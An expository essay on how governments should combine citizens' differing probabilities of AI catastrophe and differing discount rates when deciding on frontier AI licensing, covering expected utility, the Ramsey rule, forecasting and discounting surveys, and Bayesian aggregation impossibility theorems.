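# Whose beliefs and time preferences should govern collective decisions on AI risk

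## The decision to be made and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that regulates it acts for people who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much well-being in later years should count against costs today. Forming one judgement from such disagreements is an old problem in welfare economics and in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Economists know the problem best from nuclear waste and climate policy, where costs fall now and many of the people who benefit are not yet born. Frontier AI adds a difficulty because it could wipe out the population that the government is trying to serve.

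### A licence, a test and a wait

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for legal limits on his own industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sketches a law under which developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or to use it in-house. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model, and the government could block its training or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to build better ones. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

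VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the plan is far too weak. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

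The question for a legislature is whether a developer should need a licence, an outside test and a waiting period before it trains or uses a much stronger model. The United States may already have a rough version of the licence. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's framework, which was still unpublished in October, as a de facto licensing system.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much the waiting period would delay AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation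 of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are not fully independent, because they all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

A pause of a few months may not make anyone safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses to do safety research. Each extra month makes later development safer but adds exposure to danger while the developer is still learning, so the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe only if it removes more hazard later than it adds in the meantime. In one worked case, a twelve-month pause cuts that probability from 75% to 40%. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about how productive safety research is, and slower progress would make the reduction smaller.

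### Belief and expected utility

Here, a belief is a probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a person thinks an event is. The letter p stands for the probability of an AI catastrophe, an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or ends it. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person. The expected utility of a policy is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

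Suppose Ada gives a utility of 100 to a future with fast AI progress and no catastrophe, 98 to the same future arriving some months later under a licence, and 0 to human extinction. She puts the probability of extinction at 10% without the licence and thinks the licence would halve it. Her expected utility is 0.90 × 100 = 90 without the licence and 0.95 × 98 = 93.1 with it, so she supports it. Cora has the same utilities and also thinks the licence would halve the risk, but she puts the risk without it at 1%. Her expected utility is 99 without the licence and about 97.5 with it, so she opposes it. With these utilities and a licence that halves the risk, expected utility favours the licence when the probability of extinction without it is above a threshold of just under 4%.

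That threshold can change greatly with the utilities assigned to each outcome. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures outcomes by the remaining years of life of people now alive. He assumes an average of 40 such years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then beats never launching if (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where p is the chance that everyone dies. This allows a p of up to about 97%. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and a reader who counts them will not accept either threshold.

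### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

The second input is the weight given to later years. A discount factor, written D(t), is the weight given today to a benefit that arrives in t years. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. At a constant rate r, D(t) = 1/(1 + r)^t. A benefit of 1,000 in 50 years is worth about 372 today at a rate of 2%, and about 34 at 7%. Two analysts who agree on every physical consequence of a policy can therefore disagree about its value by a factor of about 11.

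Where does a rate come from? One answer, named after the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, splits it into parts:

r = δ + μg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per head, and μ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When consumption rises by 1%, an extra unit does about μ% less good, so after a year of growth it is worth about μg less. Pure time preference, δ, lowers its value a little further only because the benefit comes later.

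The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets δ at 0.5%, μ at 1 and g at 2% in its *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), which gives a discount rate of δ + μg = 2.5%. The official rate is 3.5% because HM Treasury adds one percentage point for catastrophic and systemic risks, though economists dispute whether that allowance belongs in a discount rate. With μ at 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. Consumption that grows at 2% doubles in about 35 years, so even a perfectly patient person, with δ at zero, would count a pound in 35 years as half a pound now.

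Unlike δ and μ, which express values, the growth rate g is a forecast, and people who disagree about AI disagree widely about it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think that once machines can do all economically valuable work, output growth could approach the historical growth rate of computing hardware, 20 to 30% a year. With g = 20% and the British values for the other terms, the rule gives r = 20.5%. A benefit of £1,000 in 50 years would then be worth about nine pence today. Such a low value makes some sense, because people that rich would barely notice another £1,000.

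The Ramsey rate applies to small additions to the consumption of people who exist and go on consuming, so it does not apply to extinction. When the loss is well-being itself, the μg term drops out of the formula and only δ remains. Small differences in δ then greatly change the value placed on the future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers it may bring, translates yearly discount rates on utility into population years, each roughly a year of life for everyone. At a rate of 1.4%, the future is valued at 95 population years, and at 0.05%, it is valued at 18,967.

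Whether people are patient does not settle whether they will support AI regulation, because the effect of impatience depends on when the risks and benefits arrive. In Bostrom's model, adding a pure time preference of 3% a year makes it optimal to launch superintelligence later, because centuries of extra life shrink in value while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly all of its weight. If life after a successful launch would be far better than life now, though, impatience can favour launching earlier, since waiting postpones the improvement. A high discount rate counts against a licence whose burdens come now and whose benefits come decades later, but it can favour caution when the danger is near and the reward is spread over a long future.

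### From one person's ranking to a society's

Ada can rank policies with her own p and δ, but a society needs a way to combine many rankings into one. The least controversial requirement is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one policy to another, society should prefer it too. This principle seldom decides a case by itself because, as *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) points out, almost no public project leaves every person at least as well off as before.

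Economists therefore often imagine a social planner, a decision-maker who ranks policies for the whole population. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk could not fall to zero. That willingness can disappear if utility rises without limit as people get richer, because the gains from success may then outweigh the loss from extinction. But Growiec and Prettner assume a single set of probabilities, one rate of time preference and one utility function for their planner. A government has to settle on its own, even though its citizens disagree about them.

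Cost-benefit analysis is the version of the planner's exercise that ministries use. The analyst lists a policy's effects year by year, puts a money value on each, weights uncertain effects by their probability, discounts everything to today and adds it up. A positive total usually means that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They need not do so, and Millner and Heal observe that the transfers are almost always infeasible. The alternative they describe gives explicit weights to different people's gains, but citizens also disagree about what those weights should be.

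This accounting values deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together avoid one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million and one fewer of them would be expected to die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, though this is not an amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

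Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from that same $10 million, roughly the figure US policymakers use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of national output a year, provided the spending removes the risk. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Extrapolating from tiny risks to a 1% risk is a stretch, since nobody can pay more than they have. Jones's fuller model is more modest, but most of its scenarios still support spending at least 1% of output a year, even with no value placed on future generations. How much we value the distant future may therefore not change the decision for someone with a high enough p, though it may settle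 it for someone with a low p.

### Combining inputs and admitting them

Two questions remain, and public argument tends to treat them as one. The first is what rule should turn a set of probabilities and discount rates into the numbers on which the government acts. The second is whose probabilities and discount rates should be included in that set. "Average the experts" answers both, because it makes averaging the rule and includes only experts. A critic who replies that the experts have a financial interest in AI is objecting to whose views are included, and could still accept averaging.

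Either choice can reverse the decision. Ada's 10% and Cora's 1% average 5.5%, which is above the roughly 4% at which the licence became worthwhile in the earlier example. Another respectable method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 3.2%, which is below that threshold. If Ada is a machine-learning researcher and the government admits only her belief, the figure is 10% and the averaging method no longer matters. But her expertise gives her no obvious authority over δ, so a government might admit one group's beliefs and a different group's time preferences.

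The citizens could instead vote directly on the licence. Suppose there is a third citizen, Ben, and that extinction would occur 50 years from now and do harm equal to 1,000 units of money. The licence costs 10 units today, and all three citizens think it would halve the risk.

| Citizen | p without the licence | Discount rate | Value today of halving p | Vote at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
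| Ada | 10% | 2% | 18.6 | For |
| Ben | 10% | 7% | 1.7 | Against |
| Cora | 1% | 2% | 1.9 | Against |

The licence loses by two votes to one. Yet Ada and Ben, a majority, put p at 10%, and Ada and Cora, also a majority, discount at 2%. A government that adopted the majority view on each input would value the licence at 18.6 and introduce it. The ballot result is not a reason to prefer either procedure.

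The result also doesn't carry over to the next decision. Ben and Cora voted alike for unrelated reasons. Evidence that the danger was greater than Cora had supposed could change her vote but not Ben's, since he already believes in the danger. An agency choosing between a 60-day and a 90-day wait couldn't learn a probability or a discount rate from the vote count.

A vote also settles whose views are admitted without anyone having argued for the answer. It gives every voter's belief about a technical risk equal weight and gives no weight to people not yet born. Millner and Heal make a similar complaint about market interest rates, which reflect only the preferences of the living, and warn of a "tyranny of the present". Their complaint holds even when parents care about their children's welfare and, through them, about every later generation, because a planner who also gave those later generations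 direct weight would be more patient than the parents.

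## How far people disagree about AI catastrophe and about the future

Ada's and Cora's estimates of p in the earlier example differ by a factor of ten, but real forecasters' estimates sometimes differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Economists also disagree about discount rates, but most of them can accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%.

### Experts, researchers and the public

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

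The institute asked experts for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Two experts who accept all these figures can still differ by a factor of five on the risk by 2100, solely because they expect different speeds of progress. The expert panel includes economists, but the institute does not report their median separately.

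The institute had found wide gaps in 2022, when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, puts the median probability of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 2.13% among the superforecasters and 12% among the AI experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Individual forecasts varied far more. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, forecasts of extinction ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

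Arguing changed few participants' minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. In April and May 2023 the institute tried a smaller and more intensive debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, but neither side moved much towards the other. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

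The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most. They expected one of the best of these to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. When the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the two groups gave much closer probabilities, 40% and 30%. Part of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

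The best-known survey of AI researchers is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5%, but a minority of very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. The survey was repeated in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon. More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Researchers could favour that policy at many different values of p.

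Researchers' public estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from below 0.01%, given by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

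Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is also near the alarmed end of the range. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him in September as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That statement gives no numerical probability, though, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

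Pollsters mostly ask the public to describe AI risk in words rather than give a probability. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,770 US adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said "somewhat" or "very" likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. A month later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly.

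The median member of LEAP's public panel estimated a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public panel's estimate is hard to reconcile with the YouGov poll, in which a majority said the destruction of humanity was at least somewhat likely. The polls questioned different people, and YouGov's question had no date, but many respondents may also have used "somewhat likely" to mean that they were worried.

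### Why the estimates are hard to compare

Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, "doom" means literal extinction to some people and something broader to others. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction. A machine takeover that left most people alive could count as severe disempowerment in the 2023 researcher survey but would not count as a catastrophe in LEAP.

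The same probability implies a different yearly risk when it covers a different period. Hubinger gives 10% within ten years, while the LEAP experts give 10% by 2100 under rapid progress. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's figure implies about 1% a year and the experts' about 0.14%. Hubinger's figure is also for extinction, so the real disagreement is larger still. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, however, the date made little difference. Participants asked about only the next 100 years gave a mean of 14.4%, close to the 16.2% for the version with no date. They may have expected any disaster to come within a century, or they may have paid the date little attention.

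For a legislature, the most awkward difference is what people assume about regulation. To decide on a licence, it needs to know p both with and without the licence. Williams's 70% is explicitly for a world without regulation. In most surveys, respondents have to guess at future policy, and some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A government that took the experts' 10% as the risk of doing nothing would probably understate that risk, because that figure already allows for some regulation.

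People's estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how they are asked to express them. When researchers on the 2022 tournament questioned members of the public, a change of phrasing lowered the median estimate of existential risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. That is a factor of 750,000, which is larger than the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's own forecasters. One likely reason is that odds make it easier than whole percentages to express probabilities far below 1%. With the threshold of about 4% from the earlier example, the public would support the licence under one phrasing and oppose it under the other.

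Experienced organisers make mistakes with wording too. In one LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what other panellists would say, then reported the result as if it were a probability. Readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe the error and the institute's correction.

Who chooses to answer can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question put to researchers in 2023 for the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, but the organisers had also added a remark about "unimpeded" development and offered bands instead of a blank to fill in, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023. The volunteers in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters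 predict 2025 AI progress?* were similarly pessimistic, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

### Surveys of discount rates

In 2001 Martin Weitzman published a survey that asked 2,160 economists for a single real interest rate at which to discount projects to mitigate climate change. The mean answer was just under 4%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Weitzman used that spread to argue that the rate should decline over time.

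A single discount rate mixes pure time preference (δ) with forecasts of growth and views about inequality, so Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje asked about 200 specialists for each part separately in a survey published in 2018. The mean δ was 1.1%, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. Answers for the whole discount rate ranged from 0 to 10%, but more than 90% of the specialists would accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, cite both surveys as evidence that even experts do not agree on one rate of impatience. The same four researchers who ran the 2018 survey published a survey of philosophers in 2023, in which the median δ was zero and the mean was 0.9%.

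Freeman and Groom (2026) ran the newest survey for *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which HM Treasury commissioned. They opened an online questionnaire in January 2026 and advertised it through universities, professional societies and social media. They asked people to recommend single values for δ, for μ and for growth over the next 10 and 100 years. The table gives the medians by group. Its last column applies the Ramsey rule to those medians, so it only approximates the rate that a typical member would choose.

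| Group | Answers on δ | δ | μ | Growth over 10 years | δ + μg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK academics | 22 | 0.50% | 1.00 | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| Reached through social media | 17 | 0.25% | 1.00 | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis | 12 | 0.35% | 1.10 | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| Invited experts | 9 | 0.10% | 1.40 | 1.50% | 2.20% |
| Government | 8 | 0.50% | 1.00 | 1.00% | 1.50% |
| Everyone | 68 | 0.50% | 1.00 | 1.35% | 1.85% |

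The overall median of 0.5% matches the 2018 result but only weakly confirms it. The questionnaire's introduction told respondents that the government's current δ was 0.5%, and Freeman and Groom noticed that answers clustered around the existing values. One respondent defended 0.5% because it had been the median in 2018. The groups are also small and self-selected.

Ordinary people choosing for themselves are far more impatient. Freeman and Groom report that experiments with small private payments over short periods can imply yearly discount rates of around 30%. When researchers ask people to choose on behalf of society, the rates are often close to 1% or below, although a 2026 study by Disque and colleagues found about 4%. The answers depend on how the question is framed, and few people find it easy to reason about benefits a century away.

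### Disagreement about facts and about values

Researchers can eventually check whose growth forecast was right, and they can look up market returns such as the real yield on British government bonds, which Freeman and Groom put at about 2%. But they can't determine by observation whether δ should be zero or which μ a government should use.

The 2026 survey shows that groups with different values can arrive at similar discount rates. The invited experts have the lowest δ of any group but the highest overall discount rate for the next decade. They expect faster growth than the government respondents do and also want to give less weight to gains for richer people. Over 100 years, every group's median growth forecast is 1%, and the implied discount rates lie between 1.25% and 1.5%. The experts and the government respondents both arrive at 1.5%, although the government respondents' δ is five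 times the experts'.

A forecast of 1% growth also leaves out the far faster growth that Growiec and Prettner think full automation could bring. Growth that fast would change the discount rate much more than any of the disagreements about δ in the table.

Economists have often added the risk of human extinction to the discount rate, so some answers about δ reflect a factual belief about p as well as a degree of patience. Freeman and Groom calculate that an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the figure in the Stern Review of climate economics, means a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and that 1% a year means about 63%. They exclude this risk from their own δ.

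### The two gaps compared

If a licence removes a fixed share of the risk, its expected benefit is proportional to p, so two people whose estimates of p differ tenfold will also differ tenfold on the benefit. A difference in discount rates matters more the further away the harm is. The table shows how much each disagreement changes the present value of preventing a harm 50 years from now.

| Disagreement | Low answer | High answer | Ratio of values today |
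|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, LEAP experts, slow and rapid progress | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, sceptics and worried group, 2023 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, 5th and 95th percentiles, 2022 | About 1 in a million | 37% | About 390,000 |
| δ, invited experts and government respondents, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| Discount rate, range acceptable to most specialists, 2018 | 1% | 3% | 2.7 |
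| Discount rate, lowest and highest answers, 2018 | 0% | 10% | 117 |

For dangers in the next few decades, disagreement about p usually matters much more than disagreement among economists about discounting. The difference between discounting at 1% and at 3% reaches a factor of 167, the gap between the sceptics and the worried group, only after about 260 years. Using rates that reflect private impatience would change the comparison, since a rate of 30% over 50 years gives a value about 300,000 times smaller than a rate of 1%. δ can also be decisive for anyone who values the whole future of humanity, because the total may have no limit when δ is zero.

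No data set seems to measure both p and the discount rate in the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute reports no discounting question in LEAP's ninth wave, and Freeman and Groom did not ask for a probability of AI catastrophe. The two answers may well be connected, because people who expect rapid AI progress have reason to expect both a higher p and faster growth, and faster growth raises the discount rate under the Ramsey rule.

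Separate surveys of p and discount rates cannot show who holds which combination, and the combinations can decide a vote. In the earlier example, Ben had the 7% discount rate and the licence lost by two votes to one. Suppose instead that Cora had the 7% rate and Ben had a 2% rate. The surveys would give the same results as before: two people with a p of 10% and one with 1%, and two discount rates of 2% and one of 7%. But Ben would now vote with Ada, and the licence would pass.

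## Why a group cannot average its beliefs and its values separately

A government might survey people's probabilities and values, average each separately, and choose the policy with the highest expected utility on those averages. This procedure can reject a policy that every citizen wants. Economists and statisticians have proved that any rule that combines everyone's beliefs and values into one expected-utility calculation, not only averaging, has the same problem unless it ignores some of the people it is meant to serve. The proofs build on an older and more encouraging theorem about people who agree on the probabilities.

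### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a social planner in a society where everyone ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. If the planner does so too and respects the Pareto principle, the planner must rank policies by a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities:

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

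Here u₀ is the planner's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the citizens' utilities, and the a's are the weights. Harsanyi used a weak form of the Pareto principle, under which the planner must be indifferent whenever every citizen is. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (Border, 1985) gives a short geometric proof from that premise. The premise allows zero or even negative weights. If the planner must also prefer an option whenever some citizen prefers it and nobody objects, the weights must all be positive.

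Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the idea with an example of dividing fruit between two people. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least, so a coconut counts as zero. A planner can use a fair coin in either of two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle the planner must be too.

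Because the planner maximises expected utility, half the value of pleasing both people must equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two values. When only Ann's fruit is at stake, the planner must also rank gambles exactly as she does, so the value of her gain is her own utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

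Some people dispute the premises. A planner who cared about equality might prefer the first coin toss, which treats Ann and Bob alike however it lands, to the second, which always leaves just one of them with a coconut. Critics also doubt that the numbers in the sum, which are based only on how people rank gambles, measure well-being. But for disagreements about AI, the important assumption is that Ann and Bob both believe the coin is fair. If Bob thought tails had a 60% chance, he would prefer the second arrangement, and the planner's equation would no longer follow.

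*Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) uses the economists' distinction between "risk", where the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and "uncertainty", where people have to form their own, as at a horse race. Harsanyi's theorem is about risk. AI catastrophe is much closer to uncertainty, because people who put its probability at 1% and at 40% have no record of past cases that would settle their disagreement.

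### Two groups and one deployment

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the deployment of a new frontier model, and everyone values the status quo at 0. Half the population, group 1, expects a modest benefit and thinks a catastrophe would be dreadful but is very unlikely. Group 2 thinks a catastrophe is quite likely, but it expects a large benefit if all goes well and considers the possible loss no bigger than that benefit.

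| | p | Utility if safe | Utility if catastrophe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.01 | +1 | −90 | +0.09 |
| Group 2 | 0.40 | +10 | −10 | +2.00 |
| Planner using averages | 0.205 | +5.5 | −50 | −5.88 |

Group 1's expected utility is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 90 = 0.09, and group 2's is 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 2. Both are above 0, so everyone wants the deployment. The planner averages the two beliefs to get 0.205 and the two sets of utilities to get +5.5 and −50. The planner's expected utility is therefore 0.795 × 5.5 − 0.205 × 50, or about −5.88, so the planner refuses.

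The planner refuses because averaging beliefs and utilities separately mixes the groups. Multiplying the averages gives the same answer as averaging four separate calculations, one for each pairing of a group's belief with a group's utilities. Two pairings match the real groups and give +0.09 and +2. Group 1's belief with group 2's utilities gives +9.8. Group 2's belief with group 1's utilities gives 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 90 = −35.4, which outweighs the other three together. The planner is in effect deferring to someone who thinks a catastrophe is as likely as group 2 does and as bad as group 1 does, though nobody in the population holds both views.

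Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead removes the conflict in this case. It gives a p of about 7.6%, so the planner values the deployment at about +1.29 and approves it. But suppose the model were slightly less useful, so that group 2 valued a safe deployment at +7 instead of +10. Group 2 would still be in favour, at +0.2, and group 1's figures would not change. The average utilities would now be +4 and −50, so even with p at 7.6% the planner would value the deployment at about −0.10 and reject it, although both groups favour it.

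The clash can arise even without catastrophes or very large numbers. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts an example that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Two people, Alice and Bob, choose between options x and y, with all utilities between 1 and 10. Alice puts the probability of the first of two possible states of the world at 20%, and Bob puts it at 70%. Both prefer y, which has an expected utility of 5.0 against 4.4 for Alice and 6.9 against 4.1 for Bob. But if their probabilities and utilities are averaged separately, x has the higher expected utility, at 6 against 4.45.

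### From averaging to dictatorship

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether any other procedure would do better. They considered a group that forms its own probabilities and utilities and then maximises expected utility, as a rational individual would. They required the group's probabilities to depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities (separate aggregation). They also required the group to adopt any probability that all its members share, so if every member puts p at 5%, the group does too. Finally, they required Pareto optimality, which is the Pareto principle applied to the group's choices.

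Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all of these requirements, which means the group has to copy one member's probabilities, whatever the others think. Each requirement looks modest, and a committee drafting rules for a regulator might adopt all of them without much debate.

Copying one group's belief is still not enough in the deployment example. If the planner adopts group 2's 40% but still averages the utilities, the total is 0.60 × 5.5 − 0.40 × 50 = −16.7, and the planner refuses by a wider margin than before. To respect unanimity on every possible policy, a planner who adopts group 2's belief must also drop group 1's utilities. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed in 1989 that when two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a planner can maximise expected utility and respect everything they agree on only by copying one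 of them outright.

Letting the government's p depend partly on what citizens value would not solve the problem, as Mongin (1995) showed in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*. Mongin takes a single society with its actual preferences and assumes only that the planner's ranking satisfies the Pareto principle and Savage's axioms. The statistician Leonard Savage had used these axioms in 1954 to derive both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their choices. Mongin's assumptions imply separate aggregation, so the planner's probabilities must be a weighted combination of the citizens' probabilities, and the planner's utilities a weighted combination of the citizens' utilities. If people's beliefs and values are diverse enough, the planner can satisfy both the axioms and the Pareto principle only by copying a single citizen.

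A stronger Pareto principle rules out even copying one citizen. It requires the planner to side with any citizen who has a preference when nobody else objects. A planner who copies Ada breaks this rule when Ada is indifferent, Ben has a preference and no one opposes him, because the planner will be indifferent too. Mongin shows that no solution exists under this principle unless citizens share the same probabilities or the same utilities. Discount rates cause a similar difficulty, which has its own theorems.

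### A short proof

Three years later, Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gave a version of the argument that requires only school algebra once we accept its first step. Suppose two citizens assign catastrophe probabilities of p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.40, and a planner assigns it probability p₀. We measure all utilities relative to the status quo, which has utility 0.

The first step is the part of Harsanyi's theorem that still holds when citizens disagree about probabilities. The Pareto principle requires the planner's expected utility for any policy to be a weighted sum of the two citizens' expected utilities, with weights a₁ and a₂. Each citizen's expected utility is calculated with that citizen's own probability.

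Now consider a policy that has the same result whether or not there is a catastrophe. Probabilities make no difference to its value, so

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂

Next, consider a policy that has this result only if there is a catastrophe and otherwise leaves the status quo in place. Each person multiplies the utility of the result by their own probability:

p₀u₀ = a₁p₁u₁ + a₂p₂u₂

Multiply the first equation by p₀ and subtract the second:

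a₁(p₀ − p₁)u₁ + a₂(p₀ − p₂)u₂ = 0

This must hold for every possible result, including a benefit that goes to citizen 1 and leaves citizen 2 unaffected. For that result u₂ is 0 and u₁ is not, so a₁(p₀ − p₁) must be 0. Either citizen 1 has no weight or the planner shares citizen 1's belief. The same reasoning applies to citizen 2. Since p₀ cannot be both 0.01 and 0.40, at least one citizen has no weight. They cannot both have zero weight, because the planner would then be indifferent between all policies.

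A bet illustrates the same point. Suppose group 1 would give group 2 four units of utility if an AI disaster occurred, and group 2 would give group 1 one unit if it did not. Group 1 expects to gain 0.95 units and group 2 expects to gain 1, so both want to bet. For a planner who weights the groups equally, one group's gain always cancels the other's loss, so the bet has zero value whatever probability the planner assigns to a disaster. If each group also lost 0.1 units to a fee, both would still want the bet, but the planner would oppose it. Changing the weights would not resolve the conflict, because the groups could rescale the stakes to match.

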